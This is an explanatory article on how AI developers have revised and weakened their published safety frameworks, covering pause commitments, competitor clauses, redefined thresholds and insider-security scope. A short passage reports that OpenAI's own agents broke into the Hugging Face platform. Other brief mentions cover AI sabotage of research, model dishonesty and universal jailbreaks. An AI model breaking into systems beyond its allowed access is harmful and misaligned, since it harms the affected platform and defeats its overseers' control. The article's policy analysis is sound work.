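# How AI developers revise and weaken their safety frameworks

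## What is a developer safety framework, and what counts as weakening one?

A developer safety framework is a standing public policy in which an AI company describes how it tests its most capable models for abilities that pose catastrophic risks, such as helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies first wrote these documents voluntarily, but California and the European Union now attach legal duties to them. Regulators, auditors and the public consult them to find out what a developer has promised.

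The companies also revise their frameworks. Anthropic revised its framework five times between February and July 2026. A revision can strengthen a promise, weaken it, remove it or just tidy its wording. Telling these apart requires close reading because changing a single verb can change what a company has promised.

### The parts of a framework

A typical framework lists the risks the developer watches for. It describes the tests, or evaluations, that measure whether a model has a dangerous ability, and it sets thresholds, the levels of ability at which ordinary protections are no longer enough. For each threshold it prescribes safeguards, such as security against theft of the model, filters on what users can obtain from it, and monitoring, and it specifies who makes the decisions. METR, the nonprofit that first proposed such policies in 2023, compared developers' frameworks in *Common Elements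 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the risks they most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

The frameworks typically combine thresholds and safeguards into commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y." OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets two thresholds in each risk category. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development too, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models behind these levels.

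In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first time a Critical threshold had been met. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore said that the model required stronger safeguards.

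METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 included capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development. Most developers describe their thresholds in words, while xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, rely heavily on benchmark scores. All twelve frameworks provide for revision, so a developer does not break its framework merely by rewriting it.

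Anthropic has moved furthest from the simple form. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now lists both what Anthropic itself plans to do and what it recommends that the whole industry do. The company states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It keeps more detailed plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments". To know what Anthropic has promised, a reader therefore has to check which document and which list a statement appears in.

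### Where frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first RSP on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a "beta" Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such policies, and four more signed later. Seven developers published their first frameworks within two weeks in February 2025, bringing the total to twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

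Seven of the twelve have published more than one labelled version. The dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study that compares successive versions through September 2026.

| Developer | Framework | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 Sep 2023), 2.0 (15 Oct 2024), 2.1 (31 Mar 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 Feb 2026), 3.1 (2 Apr 2026), 3.2 (29 Apr 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026), 3.4 (8 Jul 2026) |
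| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 Dec 2023), 2 (15 Apr 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 Feb 2025), 3.0 (22 Sep 2025), 3.1 (17 Apr 2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework; since 2026, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (3 Feb 2025), 2 (7 Apr 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework; renamed in December 2025 | Drafts (10 and 20 Feb 2025), then 20 Aug 2025, 30 Dec 2025, 30 Jun 2026 |
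| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 1 (8 Feb 2025), second version (Feb 2026) |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | First version (17 Jun 2024), 2.0 (7 Jul 2026) |

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic is considering an update to its RSP that would preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News article that relays TechCrunch's account of the company's updated share-offering filing.

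### What counts as a material change

Zhu counts changes to *commitments* rather than all edits, since most edits to a long policy could be matters of numbering or style. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, however loosely. A change to a commitment is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the actor, the strength of the obligation, the scope of disclosure, or the consequence.

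Suppose a developer writes, "Before release, we will have an outside laboratory test every new model for help with biological weapons, publish the results, and withhold any model that reaches the High level." Each row of the table shows one of six ways to weaken this promise.

| Dimension | What it settles | A weaker version of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models or risks the promise covers | "every new model" becomes "our most capable model" |
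| Threshold or trigger | When the duty applies | "before release" becomes "within three months of release" |
| Actor | Who does the work or makes the decision | "an outside laboratory" becomes "our own staff" |
| Obligation strength | How firmly the developer binds itself | "will" becomes "aim to" |
| Disclosure scope | What the developer reveals, and to whom | "the results" becomes "a summary" |
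| Consequence | What a given result obliges the developer to do | "withhold" becomes "add safeguards to" |

For the strength of an obligation Zhu uses a scale with four levels, from the firmest to the loosest:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", or a plain description of practice in the present tense ("we test every model")
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

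The present tense belongs at the top because a company that writes "we test every model" in a policy document is describing a standing practice that readers can hold it to. Tracking only the verbs would miss changes of scope, actor and consequence, which Zhu found make up most of the material changes. For example, the invented promise could keep "we will" through every other change in the table.

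A material change is a weakening if it makes a commitment less binding and a tightening if it makes it more binding. Removing a commitment entirely is the extreme case of weakening. A promise with no counterpart in the earlier version is an addition. Some changes both weaken and tighten a commitment, for example by applying it to more models but with a softer verb. Zhu counts these as weakenings and flags them, which biases any tally somewhat towards weakening.

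Google DeepMind's treatment of safety cases is a good test of the method. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a model's risks are acceptably low. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming", which is the practice of deliberately trying to defeat the model's protections. Seven months later, the corresponding passage in version 3.0 said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

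Both versions cover updating safety cases, but the verb has dropped from the first level of the scale to the third. Version 3.0 also adds the condition "if deemed necessary" without saying who decides. If Google DeepMind had red-teamed a model in mid-2025 and left its safety case unchanged, a critic could have cited version 2.0 against the company. The same conduct is consistent with version 3.0. There may be a sensible reason for the edit, since a company hardly needs a new document when red-teaming finds nothing new. The commitment still binds the company less than it did, which is all that "weakening" means here, regardless of motive.

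Other edits leave a commitment unchanged. Renumbering capability levels, for example, is not a material change if their scope and verbs stay the same. Meta made both kinds of edit in March 2025, when it replaced version 1.1 of its framework without changing the version number. In a list of ways it might release a model, it changed "internal deployment" to "closed deployment", a new label for the same kinds of release. But it also deleted four words, "most advanced" and "match or", from the sentence that defines which models the framework covers. Zhu reads this as narrowing the framework's scope to leave out models that match the frontier without exceeding it.

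The difference between a material and an immaterial change can be small. Zhu treats a list introduced by "including" as part of the rule, so dropping an item from it is material, but treats a list introduced by "such as" as illustration. The same Meta file changed an "i.e." to an "e.g." in its definition of a catastrophic outcome, which turned a closed list into an open one. Zhu classed that change as immaterial, though another reader might reasonably disagree.

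A commitment can disappear from a framework without being weakened. Some commitments move to a companion document, a separate policy that the developer publishes alongside the framework. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, for instance, and OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. A commitment that has moved may be harder to find but no weaker, so it makes sense to count moves separately where the evidence allows. Developers also remove some goals because they have met them, which a comparison of the old and new lists alone would not show. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company removed a goal on internal red-teaming on 19 October 2026 because it had completed the work, ahead of a target date of January 2027.

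### Weaker text, broken text and changed practice

A developer can weaken its framework, break it, or change its internal practices without changing the framework. News coverage can easily confuse these, but each requires different evidence. Comparing two versions of a framework can prove that the text became weaker, but not that the developer ever broke the old version or behaves differently under the new one.

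In its first year under the RSP, Anthropic both breached and weakened the same commitment. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of the letter of version 1.0. It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic also substituted a different set of test tasks, and its tests in one domain were not designed to establish a safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, but the late evaluations were still a breach, and comparing versions of the policy would not have revealed it because the text had not changed.

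In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Under the six dimensions, this weakens the trigger, even if Anthropic is right that slower tests are better.

Changes in practice are the hardest to see from outside. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Reading the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025, cannot settle the dispute.

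A developer can also make its practice stricter without issuing a new version of its framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes how the company had tightened its procedures since July, when its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside release. These changes are substantial, but OpenAI set them out in a blog post, and a practice that exists only there could lapse without any change to the framework.

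Similarly, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen security and alignment, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. When Anthropic issued version 3.1 of the RSP in April, it clarified that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it. It could therefore postpone the model without amending the RSP, but it could also decide against a delay next time.

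## What happened to promises to pause or withhold a model?

Anthropic could choose whether to postpone its next model because it had already given up its strongest promise to stop. Keeping a promise to pause can hurt a developer's business more than keeping most other safety promises. A company can build filters and hire security staff while its business carries on, but a pause gives competitors time to catch up or pull ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for responsible scaling policies (RSPs), described the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's first RSP.

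### Anthropic's first promise

Version 1.0 of the RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate themselves. Each level had its own deployment measures and containment measures. The containment measures were mostly security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

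Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures for the next level. It defined scaling as any broad increase in a model's capabilities, so the promise covered gains from better algorithms as well as from more computing power.

The policy also set out what would happen if a test showed warning signs during training. If the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If they were not, it would pause training and investigate, with three possible results:

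- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one, revise the policy through its formal update process, and then resume.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed into the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff including the chief executive would decide whether the danger merited deleting them.

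Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had, so a pause would hurt the company's growth but not its existing business.

The policy's weak point was that Anthropic could overrule its own tests. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic complained that the company could "retroactively declare red lines green". The critic thought the next version of the policy was far worse.

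### Interim measures in version 2.0

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the general commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But if a model turned out to need ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic did not yet have, the company would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures. These had to give the same assurance as the ASL-3 standard but could be faster or simpler to put in place. Anthropic might, for instance, block some of the model's answers or store its weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and substitute a weaker one or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It expected to need these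 stronger steps only rarely.

The promise to pause still applied to pretraining. Anthropic would not train another model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. If a model in training reached that level of capability, Anthropic would stop training it.

On paper, this was a smaller retreat than it may sound. The rule for training was still firm, and the promise to delete weights was firmer, since version 1.0 had left deletion to a meeting of executives. The weakening was mainly in deployment, where Anthropic could now keep a model in use under substitute protections if its own executives decided they were good enough.

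The LessWrong critic objected to a different part of the revision. In version 1.0, a pause depended at least initially on the results of tests chosen in advance, whereas in version 2.0 it depended on whether the company's leaders thought the model was far enough below a threshold. This description is fair, but version 2.0 also required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless the company could show that it was safely below. This rule is stricter when the evidence is ambiguous, provided the people applying it admit the ambiguity.

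### What version 3.0 requires

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the general promise with commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's stated reason is that the total risk depends on every developer, so one company's restraint may achieve little.

The new commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, these are models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. For AI research, Anthropic's threshold is compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The last row of the table follows from the other three, but Anthropic does not list it as a scenario.

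| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has matched them |
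| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Nothing specific to this situation | No |

Anthropic promises to delay in one situation where it has no lead, but only if every relevant competitor is careful. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and its security could not stop a foreign government from stealing the weights. If no rival is close, Anthropic must delay. If two rivals have equally capable models and both have solved this security problem, it must delay until its overall protection is as good as theirs. If only one has solved it, Anthropic has not promised to delay.

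Both promises to delay also require clear or strong evidence about Anthropic's rivals, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. It would then use its best judgment. Under version 2.0, Anthropic's duty to pause remained even if it didn't know what competitors were doing, but under version 3.0 that lack of knowledge may mean it has no such duty. I think this change matters more than the particular scenarios, because AI companies keep much of their security and unreleased work secret.

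Some promises hold whatever competitors do. For example, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures against chemical and biological weapons. But if a model crosses one of those weapons thresholds without being "highly capable", none of the promises to delay applies. Anthropic has also dropped its promises to withdraw a model and to delete its weights. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis from the research organization GovAI, points out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

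How much Anthropic gave up depends on how binding the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned in it that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepts that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund agree that the old commitments were conditional in principle, but they point out that the starting point has changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors lagged, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

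### Freedom to pause

In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer and that it remains free to pause outside the listed scenarios. Anthropic calls this a clarification, since it had the same freedom under version 3.0.

Any company is free to pause its own work, so the addition does little to restore the old promise. On Zhu's four-level scale, "consider" belongs on the third level, while the "commit to pause" of 2023 belongs on the first. An outsider could have accused Anthropic of breaking the 2023 promise by continuing to train, but it would be very hard to show that the company had failed to consider stopping.

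Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still included the three competitor scenarios. But by then Anthropic had changed the definition of "highly capable", which also changed when the promises to delay take effect.

### Meta's rule for high-risk models

Meta also loosened a promise to withhold models, though its change is more mixed. Its framework sorts models by risk level and assigns a measure to each. Under version 1.1, from February 2025, the measure for a "high" risk model was "Do not release". Meta would restrict the model to a small research team while it worked to reduce the risk to "moderate". In version 2, from April 2026, the measure became "Deploy with mitigations".

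Under the old rule, Meta could release a model once it had reduced the risk far enough, so the rule was never a permanent ban. The new rule still forbids release without safeguards, and Meta's conditions on deployment make part of the commitment stricter. In effect, Meta has moved closer to OpenAI's rule for "High" capability models, which also makes release depend on safeguards.

Meta's old wording kept a model rated high-risk inside the company until its rating fell. Meta can now deploy a model that is still rated high-risk, so the question becomes whether the mitigations are good enough. Zhu's method would count this mixed change as a weakening, which seems reasonable because the consequence of a high rating determines whether the public gets the model.

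### Competitor clauses side by side

Like Anthropic, some other developers tie their safeguards to other companies' behavior. A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards, or judge its own risk, based on what others have released. Some of these clauses are much easier for a developer to use than others.

| Framework | What triggers the clause | What the developer may relax | What it must disclose |
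|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, section 4.3 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | The safeguards it requires in that risk category, if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm and OpenAI stays more protective than the other developer | That it is making the adjustment, with information to support its claim to be more protective |
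| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Its own adoption of the framework's protocols | Nothing specific to the clause |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | The safeguards it requires at a threshold | The overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own |
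| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies partly on competitors' risk to justify going ahead | No listed safeguard; the comparison becomes a reason to proceed | How it compares with competitors, how this affected its decision, any benefits of proceeding, and its efforts to alert the public and encourage regulation |
| Meta, version 1.1 | No outside event; Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | The risk rating itself, and so the measure that follows from it | Nothing specific to the clause |

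OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The other developer must already have acted, OpenAI must confirm it, and OpenAI must remain the more careful of the two. Anthropic's version 2.0 required only that a competitor be on track to pass a threshold imminently. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Anthropic now requires explicit approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust for decisions in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role.

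Meta's comparison with other models is the hardest to notice because it is part of the definition of risk, which depends on what a model would "uniquely" enable. If a similar model is already available elsewhere, a new one uniquely enables less, so Meta could give it a lower risk rating without announcing that it had relaxed a safeguard.

In 2023, Anthropic rejected this kind of comparison. It measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems and explained in a footnote that counting other companies' language models could cause a "race to the bottom". It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its restrictions only if AI could help in the defense, and only in consultation with government authorities.

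### How everyone's standard could fall

Each of these clauses can look reasonable alone, but together they may lower the standard for the whole industry. In a hypothetical example with three developers, A and B start with safeguards that score 8 out of 10, while C, which has never taken much care, starts at 4.

1. C releases a dangerous model with its safeguards at 4.
2. A has a clause like OpenAI's. It confirms what C has done, concludes that relaxing its own safeguards would now add little to the overall risk, and drops to 5. It is still more careful than C.
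3. B has a clause like Google DeepMind's. It sees that neither A nor C now has safeguards like its own, and it also drops to 5.
4. C had been under pressure to catch up with A and B. Now that they have come down to meet it, C saves some money and drops to 3.
5. A and B can repeat the exercise and drop to 4.

A and B have halved their score, and neither has broken its framework.

The same thing can happen with estimates of risk. Suppose C's model creates 10 units of risk, and five other developers decide in turn whether to relax, which would add 1 unit each. The first developer sees an increase of 10 percent and calls it small. The second compares its 1 unit with the new total of 11, so its increase looks even smaller. Once all five have relaxed, the risk has risen by half, although no developer raised the total by more than a tenth. The mistake is to treat each relaxation as part of the background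 when judging the next one.

OpenAI's conditions slow the weakening of safeguards but do not necessarily stop it. If a developer must stay more careful than the competitor it cites, the weakest developer's safeguards set the minimum, and that minimum drops if the weakest developer relaxes them. Google DeepMind's clause sets no such minimum. If two developers each make their safeguards depend on the other's, both frameworks are satisfied whether both developers stay strict or both become lax.

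The process can also start by mistake. If a developer wrongly believes a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards, it may relax its own safeguards, and the rival may then respond to that real change. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation helps protect against this. A clause that applies when a competitor is "on track" to cross a threshold is more vulnerable to such mistakes, because companies often misjudge each other's progress.

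This argument assumes that companies will want to use the clauses, which permit them to relax their commitments but do not oblige them to. It also assumes that companies pay attention to each other's frameworks, for which there is some evidence. Anthropic credits its first RSP with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks. Companies could influence each other in the same way when weakening their frameworks. Williams and Freund worry that other developers may use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the transparency that Anthropic offered in exchange.

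References to competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic, for example, has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard, and Williams and Freund encourage other companies to copy this promise. But such references do less to raise standards than to lower them, because Anthropic has promised only an effort, and only where matching the safeguard would be no more burdensome for it than it was for the competitor.

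### The case against fixed rules

Anthropic replies that a fixed rule restrains only the companies that choose to obey it. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe than if that developer had kept going. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for, and it kept that statement in July.

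In the example, A could have stayed at 8, but anyone who wanted to misuse C's model could still have used it, and A might have lost customers to C. The reply is strongest when C would behave the same way whatever A did. A's strict safeguards would then protect the public only from A's own model, while C's model would do most of the damage.

Even if a competitor is reckless, the reply holds only if the careful developer reduces risk by staying at the frontier, and by more than its own model adds. Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing this, which doesn't make it false but is a good reason for someone else to check. The reply also assumes that the company can judge its competitors correctly, but a company that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to find that its rivals are close behind and careless. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if Anthropic had kept its promise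 to pause and relied on the old escape clause to avoid pausing, it would have had an incentive to call its added risk small even when it was not.

Finally, the reply treats a pause mainly as falling behind competitors. Williams and Freund suggest that a pause could also have changed what others did. If a leading company gave up revenue because it thought its own model was too dangerous, governments and competitors would have strong evidence that it was sincere, and they might act. Williams and Freund doubt that a published report calling the risk unacceptable would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. They still think the collective action problem is real, and they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

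The disagreement is therefore largely about whether competitors respond to what other companies do. If they will race ahead regardless, a unilateral pause mostly takes the careful company out of the race. But if they follow the leaders, a company that relaxes its safeguards because others are careless helps to make them more careless. Version 3.0 assumes that competitors will race ahead regardless whenever one of them is careless, and Anthropic would have to judge whether it was in such a race from incomplete information about its rivals.

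## How have thresholds, key terms and risk categories been redefined?

Anthropic's promises to delay a model apply only to "highly capable" models, so the company can change when it must delay by changing what "highly capable" means. It changed the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and left the promises in place. Other developers have also changed a number, a definition or a list of risks without rewording the commitment that depends on it.

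Developers often present changes to definitions as clarifications. One way to check is to look for a possible model that would have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. If such a model could exist, the edit loosens the rule, at least for models of that kind. If the new threshold covers every model the old one did and some others, the edit tightens the rule. For a security rule, the equivalent is an attacker that the old rule required the developer to defend against but the new one does not. The check doesn't show whether loosening a rule was wise, and it works poorly on vague thresholds, because outsiders can't tell which models cross them.

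### Thresholds that lost their numbers

A numerical threshold lets people outside the company check whether a model has crossed it. Zhu found that developers repeatedly removed numbers from thresholds and test triggers when they revised their frameworks. The table shows four cases.

| Developer and rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AI research threshold | February 2025: AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | September 2025: "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
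| xAI, limit on dishonesty | December 2025: "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" | June 2026: acceptance criteria for each risk, with no figure |
| Anthropic, trigger for full testing | May 2025: "4x or more in Effective Compute", or six months of accumulated improvements | February 2026: a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Naver, timing of reassessment | June 2024: every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | July 2026: criteria based on context, use case and impact |

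The number Google DeepMind removed was only an example, but the company also changed the sentence in two other ways. First, the sentence now refers to "historical rates", which could mean those of any period, so the threshold is easier or harder to cross depending on whether Google DeepMind picks a slow period or a fast one. Second, the old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so.

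A model that could double the pace of AI research, but that Google DeepMind has not yet put to work, would have crossed the company's old threshold but does not cross the new one. This loosening matters more than the removal of "2x", because a threshold is most useful if it triggers safeguards before anyone uses the dangerous ability. In its announcement, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

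xAI's limit was never strict. MASK is a benchmark that measures whether a model will say things it does not believe when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. A model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would have passed. Still, anyone who ran the benchmark and got a result of 60 could have shown that xAI's own rule forbade deployment. The company now asks whether each risk is "acceptable" after allowing for a margin of security, and a model that scores 60 might or might not qualify. xAI had also said it planned to add limits tied to other benchmarks. It published no explanation of the change.

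*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the developer will tolerate, often because they relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable". When a developer states its tolerance explicitly, readers can see whether a later version weakens it. xAI's revision removed one of the few explicit statements of tolerance, although it was a poor one.

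The case against Anthropic's change is weaker. Anthropic used to run a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute rose fourfold, ideally within about a month. Effective compute combines raw computing power with improvements in algorithms, so a fourfold rise means that a model performs as if it had been trained with four times as much computing power. A model that stayed below both this trigger and a second one needed no further testing, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer decided otherwise.

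Under the new schedule, Anthropic could publish a Risk Report in March and finish a far more capable model in April, and no numerical threshold would require a full assessment before the next report. It could still examine the new model under its procedure for updates on individual models between reports. Each Risk Report also covers every publicly deployed model, including those that improved too little to require an assessment under the old rule. Anthropic had always described effective compute as an open research question and said that it might replace the measure. Zhu counts the change as a weakening and notes that Anthropic announced the new schedule without saying that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

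Anthropic had already dropped two other numerical requirements in October 2024, when it also lengthened the interval between tests. The 2023 policy called for using 1 percent of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities, and for a sixfold safety buffer between the tested model and the danger level. Anthropic replaced both with general requirements, arguing that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. That may well be true, but a developer unsure how large a buffer it needs could also have chosen a larger one.

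### Which insiders the security standard covers

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic released version 2.2 of its RSP, which changed one footnote. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under its ASL-3 protections. These include a security standard that requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

The main text of the standard covers attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and "internal employees", and the footnote specifies which employees count. Before version 2.2, the footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. Since that version, Anthropic has excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, even if no government is involved.

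Anthropic also defined "sophisticated" insiders unusually, by their access to systems that process model weights rather than by their skill. The term covers insiders who have persistent access to these systems or can request temporary access. The standard still covers "basic" insiders, who have no access of either kind.

In version 2.2, Anthropic weakened the standard by no longer requiring protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights, although its list of attackers to protect against still includes "internal employees". For example, version 2.2 no longer requires protection against an engineer with standing access to systems that hold the weights who decides to copy them and sell them to a criminal gang.

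Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. ASL-3 security applies to models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons, and the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they do not significantly affect the risk. The standard also applies to models that can automate AI research, but there Anthropic worries mainly about the AI sabotaging the company's work, which does not require theft. On its website, Anthropic called the revision minor.

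Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticized the change on LessWrong shortly after the launch. He accused Anthropic of quietly lowering its requirements at the last minute so it could meet them. He pointed out that outsiders do not know how many employees can access systems that process weights, and that it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that Anthropic could keep out organized criminals without meeting the old standard, because hackers often get into a company by taking over an employee's account. He disputed the claim that theft matters little, arguing that a stolen model could spread widely or help a less careful developer speed up its research.

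Greenblatt's argument about theft is stronger than Anthropic's. A single thief could post the weights online, and many people would then have the unguarded model that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic's point about the small number of employees is harder to judge because the explanation includes no figure.

His accusation about motive is plausible but unproven, because the two texts do not show whether Anthropic would have failed the old standard on 22 May. If it would have, the old policy would have required interim measures or stronger restrictions, which would have given the company a reason to want the change. Anthropic could have avoided the suspicion by publishing the revision months earlier, or by stating whether it already met the previous standard. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that outsiders often cannot tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening, and that this may matter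 most when the change comes close to a major release.

Anthropic may still protect its weights against many of these insiders in practice. In October 2024, it described plans to remove persistent high-level access to the weights and to require more than one person to authorize access. But it called these plans non-binding, so they do not replace the requirement it later narrowed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) brings back the threat from insiders in a different form. It recommends that developers of the most capable models guard against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. But this is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not commit to follow on its own.

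OpenAI also narrowed its Preparedness Framework by adding a footnote in version 2. The footnote says that models distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Zhu notes that none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions this. Most such models are probably no more dangerous than the original, but fine-tuning can teach a model new skills, and only the word "ordinarily" leaves room for additional measures when it does.

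### The promise to define the next safety level

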